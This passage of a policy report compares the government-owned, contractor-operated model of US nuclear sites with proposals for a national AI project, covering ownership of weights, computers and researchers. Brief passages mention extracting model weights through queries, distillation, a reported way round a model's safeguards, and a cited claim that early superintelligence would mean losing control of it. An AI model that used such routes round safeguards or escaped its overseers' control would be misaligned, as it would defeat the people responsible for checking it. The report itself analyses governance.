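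In 1949, General McCormack wanted AT&T to take a fee so that the AEC could make the company pay for blunders. Honeywell's contract at Sandia shows how his idea works in practice.

Honeywell's subsidiary receives a fixed fee and can also earn an award fee, which depends on how NNSA rates its work each year. In the 2023 fiscal year it could have earned up to $43.6 million, of which $34 million was fixed, so less than a quarter depended on the rating. It received $42.8 million, about $800,000 less than the maximum, according to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 28 No. 03*.

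In the 2025 rating, the part at risk came to about $10.7 million. According to NNSA's *Performance Evaluation Report* (2025), 40 percent of this depended on nuclear weapons work and only 10 percent on a goal that combined safety and the environment with security, finance, legal work, computing, emergency planning and purchasing. NNSA found that Sandia had "recurring events and inconsistent or ineffective corrective actions" in its handling of safety incidents. It awarded 85 percent of the money for that goal, so the contractor lost about $160,000 for shortcomings across all seven areas.

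Sandia received $5.8 billion that year, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *By the Numbers* (2026). If the fixed fee was about the same as in 2023, Honeywell's total fee was around $44 million, or about 0.75 percent of that funding. Union Carbide earned a little under 2 percent at Oak Ridge. The government is therefore not overpaying by historical standards, but a fee this small also limits the size of any penalty taken from it. However, the weapons goal also requires safe work, and a serious accident could cost the contractor far more than $160,000 and lead to the loss of the contract.

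Overall, NNSA rated Sandia's contractor "Excellent" and gave it 92 percent of the award fee. High marks are common. The contractor at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory in California also got an "Excellent" and received $46.6 million of a possible $51.1 million, according to *What NNSA’s FY 2025 Performance Evaluation Report Tells Us About Lawrence Livermore* by Tri-Valley CAREs, a local campaign group. The company cleaning up old waste at Los Alamos earned 95 percent of its fee, or $15.8 million (Los Alamos Daily Post's *DOE Environmental Management Los Alamos Field Office Awards N3B 95 Percent*).

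These contractors may be very good, but the Department of Energy (2026) wrote that the one operating Savannah River had been "negligent in reporting project slips and challenges" on one construction project. The contractor had reported the project as "green" while design delays were holding up later work. The department still rated the contractor's weapons work "Excellent". Both judgements could be right, since the tasks are separate, but a contractor that hides delays on one job should probably not expect full trust on the other.

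### Contractors that check their own work

The department does not have enough people to inspect everything, so it requires contractors to find, report and fix their own mistakes. It calls the procedures for this a contractor assurance system. Officials are supposed to check how well each system works and then decide how closely to watch that contractor.

GAO's August 2026 report covered three cleanup contracts, worth $10 billion at Hanford, $6.4 billion in Idaho and $2.1 billion at Los Alamos. The department's local offices had declared the systems at Hanford and Idaho effective. Neither office had defined what "effective" meant or set criteria for judging it.

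At Hanford, the contractor reviewed a sample of 33 problems from the two most serious categories and found that it had improperly closed 13 of them with too little documentation. In Idaho, the contractor recorded 15 incidents in eight months that put workers at risk of too much radiation. In some, workers had not worn dosimeters, the badges that measure exposure, or had ignored the boundaries of radioactive areas. One official said the system could be called effective because it detected the pattern, or ineffective because that took 15 incidents. Officials at the cleanup office's headquarters had not heard about the pattern.

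The worst failure was at Los Alamos, where the contractor discovered in 2023 that workers at three nuclear facilities were not properly qualified for some of their tasks, including handling nuclear material. The discovery stopped work and delayed waste disposal by 90 days. A review the contractor commissioned that year found that staff were reluctant to report problems and that managers pressed them to classify problems as minor. Yet the department's fee decision for the same year listed the contractor's progress with its assurance system as a strength. GAO found no sign that any of the three contractors had lost money because its assurance system was weak.

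GAO chose these contracts partly for their size, so they may not be typical. But a wider study by the department's inspectors in 2024 reached a similar conclusion. Contractors had mishandled a quarter of a sample of about 4,000 safety problems at nine sites. Four contractors had labelled hundreds of rule breaches as optional improvements or suggestions, and so fixed them late or not at all.

These results are to be expected when a company reports on itself and is paid according to how well it seems to be doing. The fee was meant to make contractors answer for their failures, but it also gives them a reason to play failures down. AT&T had no fee to lose at Sandia, so it didn't have this reason. Officials told GAO that contractors have an interest in presenting favourable figures and may leave out unfavourable ones.

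The department accepted all four of GAO's recommendations, including that it define an effective system and write consequences for a poor one into its contracts. GAO put the department's management of contractors on its list of programmes at high risk of waste, fraud and mismanagement in 1990, and despite earlier promises, the weapons and cleanup programmes are still on it. One obstacle is that contractors keep their accounts differently, so GAO notes that even NNSA and Congress have had trouble working out a programme's total cost.

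### Fewer officials to watch them

The Office of Environmental Management had 1,272 federal staff in fiscal year 2023 and 856 at the end of 2025. GAO's *Nuclear Waste Cleanup* (2026), published in May under the same title as the March report, puts the vacancy rate at 45 percent. Most of those who left in 2025 accepted the Trump administration's deferred resignation offer. The office's contractors employ more than 25,000 people, or about 29 for each federal employee.

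At Carlsbad, New Mexico, where the government buries some of its nuclear waste deep underground, all four jobs overseeing the facility were empty, according to the news site NOTUS. A department spokesperson replied that the office still had the expertise it needed. That is hard to reconcile with the department's own 2023 estimate that it needed 1,515 people.

NNSA's ratio is similar, at roughly 1 to 30. It had about 1,800 staff overseeing more than 55,000 contractor employees in 2024 (FEDmanager's *NNSA Must Budget for More Staff*). Its office at Sandia had 88 posts in 2025 and 82 in 2026, according to the Department of Energy's *Federal Salaries and Expenses*. In 2025, each official there was responsible for about $66 million of the laboratory's spending. NNSA has asked Congress for money to expand its staff from 1,846 to 1,992.

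The ratio of overseers to employees is a poor measure of how good the oversight is. Just after the war, the Army had 54 people overseeing Clinton Laboratories, about one for every 40 employees, and Wigner still found them unbearable. The ratio is about the same today, but officials are now responsible for buildings that hold large amounts of plutonium and for projects costing billions, and they depend much more on what contractors tell them.

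Reformers have argued for decades over whether the government controls its contractors too much or too little. When AT&T announced in 1992 that it would give up Sandia, Narath complained of growing federal requirements. In November 2015 a House committee held a hearing on recommendations from a commission that had studied the national laboratories. According to the Congressional Research Service, some members of Congress want to balance responsible oversight with efficiency. NNSA started another internal review in January 2022, and several of its recommendations again concerned purchasing and programme management, according to GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2025).

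The department is now loosening control. In March 2025 the Secretary of Energy ordered changes that would let lower-ranking people approve construction projects costing up to $300 million and would limit independent reviews of projects costing between $300 million and $1 billion. The department's Office of Science has already given laboratory directors, who work for the contractors, the power to approve key stages of 20 projects at nine laboratories. GAO's *Department of Energy* (2026) says it is too early to see any effect, but warns that with fewer reviews, officials may discover problems late and have less reason to trust cost estimates.

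Lack won AT&T similar freedom in 1949, and Sandia did well under it. But AT&T earned nothing from Sandia and could leave whenever its contract ended, so the AEC had less reason to suspect its motives. The department is giving some of that freedom to contractors that earn fees, just as it has lost a third of the officials who oversee the cleanup.

### How good is the companies' defence?

The best argument for the companies is that they built quickly. DuPont had Hanford's first reactor running 21 months after it signed its letter contract, and it finished the first reactor at Savannah River in about two years. Nobody has shown that a federal agency could have done the same. Companies still run some production well. Williams told Congress that NNSA had produced the first B61-13 bomb almost a year early and that tritium production had risen from 223 grams in 2007 to 3,300 grams in 2025. These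 are real achievements, though he was asking for $32.8 billion at the time and naturally chose good examples.

The recent construction projects suggest that contractors are not always fast. DuPont built Hanford during a war, with almost unlimited money and General Groves to settle arguments, while the contractors at Y-12 have had none of these conditions. Speed at Hanford therefore seems to have depended on the emergency and on DuPont's skill at least as much as on the type of contract.

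Another argument is that contractors' scientists can speak more freely than officials, because the government does not employ them. Federal rules require research centres such as Sandia to be objective and independent, and this sometimes works. In 2025, for example, NNSA praised Sandia's contractor for finding flaws in the safety analysis of a research reactor and restricting the reactor's use until the flaws were dealt with. At Los Alamos, however, employees of the cleanup contractor were reluctant even to report problems inside their own company. Contractors' employees still have to please managers whose company is paid by the government.

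The companies' strongest defence is that the government chose the targets and budgets. It decided how much plutonium to make at Hanford, and it left Y-12's workers in buildings from the 1940s. A federal workforce with the same orders and money would probably have left much of the same waste. But this defence covers only what the government knew about. If a contractor reports a late project as "green" or records a breach of the safety rules as a suggestion, the government is choosing targets and budgets based on false information.

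## Which proposed national AI projects would use this model?

Most proposals for a national AI project would have companies do the technical work, as they did at Hanford and Sandia, but few specify whether the government would own the result. The proposal most like Sandia is for a laboratory that would test advanced AI models, not build them.

Developers make an advanced AI model in a training run, in which thousands of specialised chips process huge amounts of data for weeks or months. The run produces the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. A national project would therefore have to settle who owns the computers, who owns the weights, who employs the researchers, and who decides when to train and release a model.

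In an AI project run on the same terms as Hanford, a company would employ the researchers and the government would own or decide everything else. The leading AI companies now employ their researchers, own their models' weights, and either own their computers or rent them from larger technology firms.

### Calls for a new Manhattan Project

The idea of a national AI project became prominent in 2024, partly because of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In "The Project", part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the government would be running a project to build superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people. He expected the leading companies to merge their efforts more or less voluntarily, Congress to pay trillions of dollars for chips and electricity, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site.

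Aschenbrenner was much clearer about who should control superintelligence than about who should own it. He thought it would at first be the most powerful weapon in existence, and that no chief executive should command it. He suggested that the Defense Department might deal with AI companies as it does with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or that the government might form a joint venture with them and the big cloud computing companies. He also did not rule out putting the researchers on the government's payroll. A defence contractor can develop a weapon in its own factory and then sell it, whereas a joint venture might give the government a share in the computers and model weights from the start.

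In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, also called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) and acquire it. The commission defined AGI as AI that at least equals people at every kind of thinking. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that this was the first of the commission's 32 recommendations. The commission wanted Congress to let officials sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies. It also wanted the Pentagon to give the project a "DX" rating, its highest priority for supplies.

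The commission cited the Manhattan Project as its model but did not specify that the government would own the facilities, so its proposal could amount to ordinary procurement on a very large scale. "Acquiring" AGI might mean owning the weights, holding a copy or buying a licence, and the contracts could pay for government data centres or for the companies' own.

### Two plans for the Energy Department

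Daniel Poneman, Deputy Secretary of Energy from 2009 to 2014, made the most direct case for the contractor model in *Putting the [Department of] Energy into AI, and Vice Versa*. He thought simply copying the Manhattan Project would not work because private companies already had most of the investment and intellectual property in AI, but he thought its contractor structure was still useful. Roosevelt had enlisted DuPont and Union Carbide because the government lacked the technical and managerial capacity to do the job. The Department of Energy still relied on contractors, with more than 95,000 contractor employees supervised "at least theoretically" by some 14,000 officials.

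He wanted something more modest from the laboratories than these precedents suggest. The laboratories would use their supercomputers and experts to help several AI companies, and would protect each company's secrets from the others. His example was Idaho National Laboratory, which helps competing firms develop new reactors and assigns them separate teams of scientists. The government would own the laboratories' computers, but each company would keep its intellectual property, presumably including its model weights. This is closer to the access permits of the 1950s, which let companies use government knowledge in their own businesses, than to Hanford.

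Gladstone AI, a firm that advises on AI and national security, also favoured the Energy Department, but for a much larger project. Harris and Harris (2025) based the firm's report, *America's Superintelligence Project*, on a year of interviews with more than 100 specialists, including AI researchers, intelligence officers and former special forces soldiers. They concluded that if one department oversaw the project, it would probably have to be Energy, because of its experience with supercomputers, energy and security. Most of the energy and defence specialists they asked, including some inside the government, doubted that officials could run the work day to day, so the department would supervise while AI companies built the model.

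Harris and Harris also doubted that Congress would pay for the whole project. The biggest cloud companies expected to spend $300 billion in 2025, mostly on AI, an amount equal to almost a fifth of the federal discretionary budget. Harris and Harris suggested that private investors continue to pay for making the AI more capable, in return for profits from any model that the project could safely sell. The government would pay for security, oversight and research on keeping the AI under control, which investors have less reason to fund.

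These terms differ greatly from those of the 1940s, when the companies put up no capital and DuPont and AT&T earned nothing. Investors who had paid for the computers would probably expect to own them, though Harris and Harris do not settle who would. They mention one option closer to the old model, in which the department would sponsor a group of federally funded research and development centres (FFRDCs) to oversee the project. They also want the overseers to talk directly to researchers, because they repeatedly heard that AI companies filter what they tell the government. The Energy Department has had the same problem with its cleanup contractors.

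### A partnership with allies

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposed a partnership between the United States, allied democracies, and the leading AI and chip companies. The partners would jointly buy the next generation of chips, build a large computing centre and train a model there. If that went well, they would buy the following generation and train a bigger model. Chipmakers might eventually sell their best chips only to the partnership, so that no company could train the largest models alone.

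Belfield is more specific than most about ownership and control. The partnership would own the newest chips, at least until it replaced them. The US government would probably make the main decisions after consulting its partners, who could object or withdraw. The finished model might run only on the partnership's computers, or licensed companies and agencies in each country might receive the weights. He compares the second option to a central plant that enriches uranium and sends it to power stations under inspection. Inspecting licensees would be harder, though, because they could copy the weights, whereas a power station uses up its uranium.

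His main precedent is the F-35 fighter program rather than a government laboratory. Lockheed Martin leads the program, with subcontractors from several allied countries. He admits that the F-35 became notorious for delays and cost overruns. He does not say who would employ the AI researchers, but he wants the companies to be willing partners that can profit from the work.

### Control without ownership

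Some AI policy researchers think the government will get most of what it wants without owning anything. They expect "soft nationalisation", in which officials gradually gain more control over companies that remain private. As its worries about national security grew, the government might first require reports on large training runs, then post officials inside the companies, require approval for each run, restrict who may buy the models, and take seats on the boards. The researchers are mainly predicting this, not recommending it, and the process has no fixed end point. If officials eventually decided on every training run and release, the government would have much of the authority it had at Hanford, but the company would still own the computers and the weights and bear the financial risk.

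The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes using a contractor for a smaller task. The Department of Commerce would sponsor a new FFRDC to measure what AI models can do, look for security flaws, and advise on technical standards and export controls. An outside organisation would manage the center, mainly to avoid federal hiring rules. AI companies often pay new PhDs twice the government's usual pay cap, and they pay senior researchers five times the cap or more. DuPont kept its engineers at Hanford on company salaries for a similar reason.

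A small version of the laboratory would have dozens of staff and cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The federation compares the full version to the Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and a budget of $130 million. Either version would be affordable because the laboratory would mostly experiment on models that companies had already trained. It might build small models for research, but it would not compete with the companies.

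The table compares these proposals with the arrangement at the old nuclear sites. "Open" means that the proposal does not settle the question.

| Proposal | Owns the computers | Owns the weights | Employs the researchers | Decides on training and release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor model, applied to AI | Government | Government | Operating contractor | Government |
| Aschenbrenner | Open | Open | Open | Government |
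| US-China commission | Open | Open, though the government would "acquire" AGI | Companies, probably | Open |
| Poneman | Government, for those in its laboratories | Companies, probably | Companies and laboratory contractors | Open |
| Harris and Harris | Open | Open | Companies, mostly | Government supervises, details open |
| Belfield | Partnership | Open, with copies possibly going to licensees | Open | US government, after consultation |
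| Soft nationalisation | Companies | Companies | Companies | Companies, under growing government control |
| Federation of American Scientists | Open (laboratory may buy or rent) | Companies, for the models it tests | Operating contractor | Companies, for the models it tests |

The gaps are mostly in the first two columns. People who want a national project tend to start with who should control superintelligence and how to keep China from stealing it, so ownership seems like a detail. When Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act in the 1940s, ownership was one of the first things it settled.

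### How likely is a government-led project?

The most careful estimate comes from a 2025 forecasting workshop, described in *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*. Six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy met online for three hours. They first made their own estimates, then read one another's reasons, looked at data on 35 earlier American technologies, discussed their disagreements and made final estimates. The organisers averaged the answers without seeking a consensus.

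Participants estimated the chance that a government-led project would develop the first AI system to make research on AI algorithms ten times as fast. They had to assume that somebody in the United States would develop this system by the end of 2035.

The organisers' definition of such a project required the government to decide whether and when to start and stop training, to obtain the finished model, and to be free to use it. A company's project would not count merely because the President received daily reports and could halt it. It also would not count if the government stayed out of the training and a law then made the company hand over a copy.

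| Form of government-led project | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Consortium of two or more laboratories, public or private | 14% |
| One private contractor | 9% |
| One government laboratory | 4% |
| Nationalisation, with a private project moved to a government laboratory | 4% |
| One company compelled by law | 3% |
| Any of these | 34% |

A new Sandia for AI would come under the 4 percent estimate for a government laboratory, not the 9 percent for a private contractor. The organisers counted a laboratory as the government's if an agency owned it, even if a private organisation ran it, and gave Lawrence Livermore as an example. The private contractor would work in its own laboratory, much as DuPont made TNT in its own plant between the wars. But such government laboratories could also join a consortium or take over a nationalised project.

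Four participants thought government laboratories were too far behind the companies in computing power and especially in talent. Four favoured a consortium because the government would not want to pick a winner among several strong companies. Four also thought companies might build the system before a slow-moving government had organised anything. The main reason for expecting a government project was national security, particularly if China seemed to be catching up.

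Participants were very unsure. The forecasters' average estimate was 28 percent and the policy experts' was 40 percent, with an average 90 percent confidence interval of 11 to 61 percent. The historical data did not narrow this range much. The government had led 78 percent of the very expensive projects in the sample but only 23 percent of the past advances in AI. Weighting all five groups of technologies equally gave 59 percent, well above both average estimates.

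Eleven people cannot give a precise probability here, and their final answers stayed close to their first ones. But they ranked the options in much the same order even when they disagreed about the total, so the ranking is probably more reliable than the numbers. The argument about time is also stronger than it was at the workshop, because by December 2026 the government had not announced a project that would meet the definition.

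If a national AI project did begin, participants thought a civilian agency was slightly more likely to control it than the military or the intelligence agencies, by 54 percent to 46. Some expected the Defense Department to get control because of its large budget, while others pointed to the Energy Department's supercomputers and experience with contractors.

### The Genesis Mission

The Energy Department is already using its contractor-run laboratories for a national AI programme, but with a different aim. The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by order in November 2025, is meant to use AI to speed up science in fields such as fusion, biotechnology, critical materials and semiconductors. The order compared the mission's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project.

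The Trump administration's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) made the Secretary of Energy responsible for joining the department's supercomputers, secure cloud computers and scientific data into one platform. Researchers are to use it to train specialised scientific models, and to plan and run experiments with AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision). The order gave the department 270 days, until August 2026, to try to get the platform working on at least one problem.

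Darío Gil, the Department of Energy's under secretary for science, directs the Genesis Mission. It draws on all 17 national laboratories and about 40,000 scientists, engineers and technical staff, according to the department's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025). Since contractors run all but one of these laboratories, the contractor model is already in use for AI. The government owns the supercomputers, and the contractors employ most of the researchers. Trump's order left the Secretary of Energy to write policies on ownership of the results, licensing and trade secrets, including for discoveries from experiments that AI directs.

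In July 2026 the Department of Energy chose the first Genesis Mission projects, nearly 300 in all, after receiving applications from all 50 states (Department of Energy, *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected*, 2026). Washenko reported that several federal agencies were contributing to the mission (*US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI*, 2026). Los Alamos and Sandia will lead 13 projects, on subjects including fusion, nuclear fuel and critical minerals (Horwath, *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission*, 2026).

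More awards in October brought the first year's total to 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). The department now talks of "Super Intelligence" for science, but it is spreading the money over hundreds of research projects rather than funding one enormous training run. The whole $5 billion is about a sixtieth of what the big cloud companies expected to spend in 2025 alone.

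The Genesis Mission depends on companies for the most capable general models. Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others have promised it $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). The credits let researchers use a company's computers for free, but the company still owns the computers. General Electric learned about reactors in a laboratory that the government had bought, whereas government laboratories in the mission are learning to use models that companies have built.

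After a year, Gil described the goal as an "Internet of Science". He also disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to the mission, according to Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026).

### Private data centres at old nuclear sites

The government is also offering companies land for AI data centres. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose sites at Oak Ridge, Paducah, Savannah River and Idaho National Laboratory. By December 2025 it had invited proposals to build and power data centres at each site, according to GovWin's *Genesis Mission Launched to Address Scientific Challenges* (2025). Union Carbide once ran Oak Ridge and Paducah, and DuPont ran Savannah River.

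In a reversal of the old arrangement, a data centre company would supply the buildings and computers as well as the staff, and the government would supply little more than the site. If demand for AI fell, the company would be left with the idle machines. Owning the land would not give the government the weights of any model trained there or a say in the model's release, though it could ask for both in the lease.

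### US policy in December 2026

The government has meanwhile gained some control over the release of AI models without owning them. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework in which companies would give officials access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and stated that it did not create a licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI limited the release of another model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

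This looks more like soft nationalisation than Hanford. Officials kept finished models off the market, but they neither decided when to train them nor took over the weights. Some AI companies also have defence contracts, but these let the government use a model without owning it.

Congress is considering more formal controls. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three main proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would go further by putting government evaluators inside the companies and letting the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. Officials could then influence training as well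 as release, but the companies would still own their computers and employ their researchers.

Some of the support for outright nationalisation has come from inside the companies. During a visit to one AI laboratory, a researcher took Jeremie Harris of Gladstone AI aside and urged him to recommend it, and others did the same. Belfield thinks nationalisation is very unlikely, because buying the companies at market value would cost trillions of dollars, and taking them for less would meet fierce legal and political opposition. One participant in the forecasting workshop also warned that employees might resign in protest. In June the government got two models withdrawn without buying anything, which weakened the case for nationalisation in one respect, but this did not give it the model of its own that the US-China commission wanted.

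## Would the model suit a national AI project?

The contractor model would poorly suit a national project to build the most capable general AI model, though it could work for some smaller jobs. Hanford and Sandia depended on conditions that their contracts did not create. The government was the only buyer and owned what was hardest to get, and its contractors made their money from other products, such as nylon, turbines or telephones. The leading AI companies, by contrast, already sell what the government would be hiring them to make.

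### A product with one buyer

After 1946 only the government could own plutonium, and nobody else had a use for an atomic bomb, so AT&T lost almost no sales by giving the government what Sandia designed.

The government is one of many customers for AI models. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes the leading companies as tied to cloud contracts, business customers and consumer products. The government also cannot always dictate terms. Early in 2026 the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic because the company had ruled out using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

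The government might instead become the only buyer of the strongest models and leave weaker ones to the market. Companies already keep some of their best models to themselves. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on figures that Anthropic released in December, the company had an unreleased model in November that scored 186.3 on its internal capability index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, its strongest released model. Anthropic was using the unreleased model internally, and such models can speed up work on later products. A company that let only the government use its best model would give up far more than AT&T did.

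Officials could try to compel companies under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on supplies for national defence. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, suggests that a literal reading of the Act might let the President take so much computing capacity that nobody outside the project could train the largest models. She adds that people disagree about whether this is feasible. Belfield reads the Act more narrowly, as mainly a power to make companies fill government orders first.

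### Keeping the product on the site

Hanford's plutonium moved between guarded government sites, and any theft would have left some of the stock missing, whereas copying a model's weights leaves the originals in place. The file may run to terabytes, but AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) notes that anyone with unrestricted access could copy it easily.

Using a model exposes it further. Outsiders can train a smaller model on its answers, a technique called distillation, and researchers have extracted parts of one OpenAI model just by sending it queries. Sella Nevo, who led a RAND study of AI security, told AI Frontiers that nobody yet has a reliable way to ensure that attackers cannot extract an AI system's weights once it is online.

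The government could avoid much of this danger by letting only people with clearances use the AI model, on isolated networks. That would be enough for some purposes. The Cairo Review cites reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) was using Anthropic's Mythos model to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. But isolation would delay the economic benefits, and Harris and Harris want a national project to end by letting ordinary Americans use what it builds.

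### Computers or know-how?

The AEC owned the reactors and the material in them, so a contractor that quarrelled with it could not make plutonium somewhere else. Owning the computers in an AI project would give the government much less control, although they are the obvious equivalent because they are expensive and easy to fence off.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress, meaning better methods of building models, had accounted for most of the recent gains in capability. Most of the Claude models that the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, which is the threshold in California's and New York's laws on frontier AI. Anthropic has argued for a lower threshold since June, so the figures support its own case,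 but companies rarely publish such data and these are the best available.

The advantage of owning large computers also fades. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the computation needed to train a model to a given level of capability falls about sixfold each year. If a model needed 36 weeks on the government's machines, an equally capable one would need six weeks a year later and one week the year after that. By then many more companies could afford to train one. The machines also become outdated quickly. Poneman observed that the Energy Department has traditionally developed its supercomputers in six-year cycles, while Nvidia and AMD had announced new AI chips every year.

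Still, know-how is of little use without computers. Kaplan calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need it to run experiments, generate training data and carry out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, adds that many new methods help mainly in large training runs. In his invented example, one method makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a large run four times.

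Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula that combines the two:

progress is proportional to (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45

Suppose the government moved a company's research to its own site and doubled the computing power, but lost half the research labour. The rate of progress would be multiplied by 2^0.45 × 0.5^0.55, or about 0.93, making the project 7 percent slower than the company had been. To keep the old pace, the government would need about 2.3 times the computing power. The exponents are another analyst's assumptions, so the exact figures matter less than the general result that extra machines are a costly substitute for missing researchers.

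AI now does some of that research labour. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attributed 80 percent of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's research to AI itself. Tadepalli puts the share below half after allowing for growth in computing. On either estimate, government ownership has an advantage it lacked in 1946. DuPont's engineers took their experience with them when they left Hanford, but a government that owned the weights would keep the AI that had done part of the research. It would need to own the training code and the weights as well as the computers, and the code and weights are what an AI company would least want to give up.

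### A contractor with another business

DuPont could treat plutonium as a temporary duty because it had nylon to go back to, whereas AI models are the core business of Anthropic and OpenAI. General Electric is the nearest historical parallel, since it ran Hanford to learn an industry it meant to enter, but in 1946 it had no commercial reactors to protect.

If the government hired a contractor new to AI, such as a university, Battelle or Honeywell, it might learn to build AI models, but it would start well behind the AI companies. Union Carbide also knew little about separating uranium at first, but it could learn from scientists who were already working for the government. Today the AI companies have most of the knowledge and guard it. The supercomputing specialist Lockwood, in *government's role in AI*, thinks the government has missed its chance to lead, and points out that people are making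 fortunes in AI by being a few months ahead.

A big cloud computing company would be a stronger candidate because it already has data centres, engineers and other sources of income. But it would have conflicts of interest. Amazon, for example, supplies AI companies with computing power, and The Cairo Review cites reports that its cloud division told officials about a possible way round the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 before the government restricted that model in June. A cloud company may be well placed to notice such problems, but AI companies would be wary of one that hosted their models while running the government's competing project.

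### Officials who can judge the work

Hanford's output was easy to specify in grams, and Chicago's scientists could check DuPont's decisions. AI has no equally good unit. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. A contract that set a target for loss would have rewarded the weaker of two OpenAI models, GPT-4.5 and o3. GPT-4.5 had the better loss (0.876 against 0.902, where lower is better). But o3 had more reinforcement learning, and it scored 149 on Anthropic's capability index against 137 for GPT-4.5, according to 机器之心.

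Officials would therefore have to rely on people who understood the work, most of whom are at the companies. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, got unusually good access to Anthropic for its October assessment. It could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

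Government ownership would make oversight easier. METR's access depended on an agreement with Anthropic, while the AEC could demand Sandia's records at any time. Private oversight is also improving. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to place outside evaluators in the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk staff, and OpenAI has made a similar commitment. But a right to see records is of little use without enough experts to read them. The Energy Department already struggles to oversee its cleanup contractors, and it would have to compete with AI companies to hire people who could oversee a national AI project.

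### Losses that money can cover

Most of the claims from an explosion at Hanford would have come from people who lived nearby. Even so, the Comptroller General recognised in 1949 that Congress might have to vote extra money after a disaster at Sandia.

An AI model can cause harm wherever someone uses it. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, observes that the damage comes when people turn a released model to malicious ends. After a theft, it might be impossible to prove which model an attacker had used. No indemnity could compensate for some of the possible losses. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think that building superintelligence soon would by default lead to losing control of it, and that the likely result would be human extinction.

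For lesser disasters, the government can reasonably accept liability, since it would decide what to build and when to release it. But AT&T's indemnity also covered negligence. DuPont at least had a reason to be careful because its own staff worked beside the reactors, whereas an AI company's staff would usually be no closer to the harm than anyone else. A sensible contract would cover losses from work the government had ordered and leave the company liable for its own products, which requires a way to distinguish the two.

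### AT&T's terms applied to an AI company

Suppose a leading AI company agrees to run a government laboratory on the terms that AT&T accepted in 1949. The government builds a data centre in New Mexico, fills it with chips and asks for a secret model more capable than anything on sale. The company sets up a subsidiary with $1,000 in capital, takes no fee and bills the government for its costs.

Parts of the model would work well for a national AI project. As at Sandia, an auditor could judge the cost of electricity, guards or moving a researcher's family against good industrial practice. The government would own the buildings and most of the equipment, so a new operator could take them over.

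Staffing would be the first difficulty. AT&T took over a trained workforce at Sandia and had to send very few of its own people. The government has no comparable workforce that knows how to train a leading AI model, so the company would have to send many of its own researchers. Some of them would have built its commercial model and would expect to return to that work.

Suppose one of them finds a way to halve the cost of training. Under AT&T's terms, the government decides who owns the invention, and the company gets a licence that its competitors can get too. AT&T could accept that when Sandia invented a better clean room, because it made its money from telephones. The AI company would give competitors a cheaper way to make its main product and earn no fee.

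The government could keep the method secret instead. A month later, the company's commercial team might discover it independently. Under a rule like the one for Restricted Data, their discovery would also be secret, even though the company had paid for the work. Without such a rule, nobody could be sure whether the team had discovered the method or heard about it from a colleague who had returned from New Mexico.

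The company and the government would also argue over costs. An experiment on training methods might improve both the government's model and the company's own, and the company would have a strong incentive to charge it to the government. AT&T had less opportunity to do this at Sandia because few experiments on bomb components would also have improved its telephone network.

| AT&T's term at Sandia | What happens with an AI company | Does it carry over? |
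|---|---|---|
| Government pays all costs, judged by good industrial practice | Works for buildings, power and wages, but not for research that helps both models | Mostly |
| No fee | Company lends its best researchers and gains nothing its competitors cannot also get | Only for a small project |
| Separate subsidiary, using existing staff | Subsidiary is easy to set up, but there are no existing staff | Partly |
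| Specialists on loan from the parent company | They return with knowledge that improves the commercial model | No, without a long gap between jobs |
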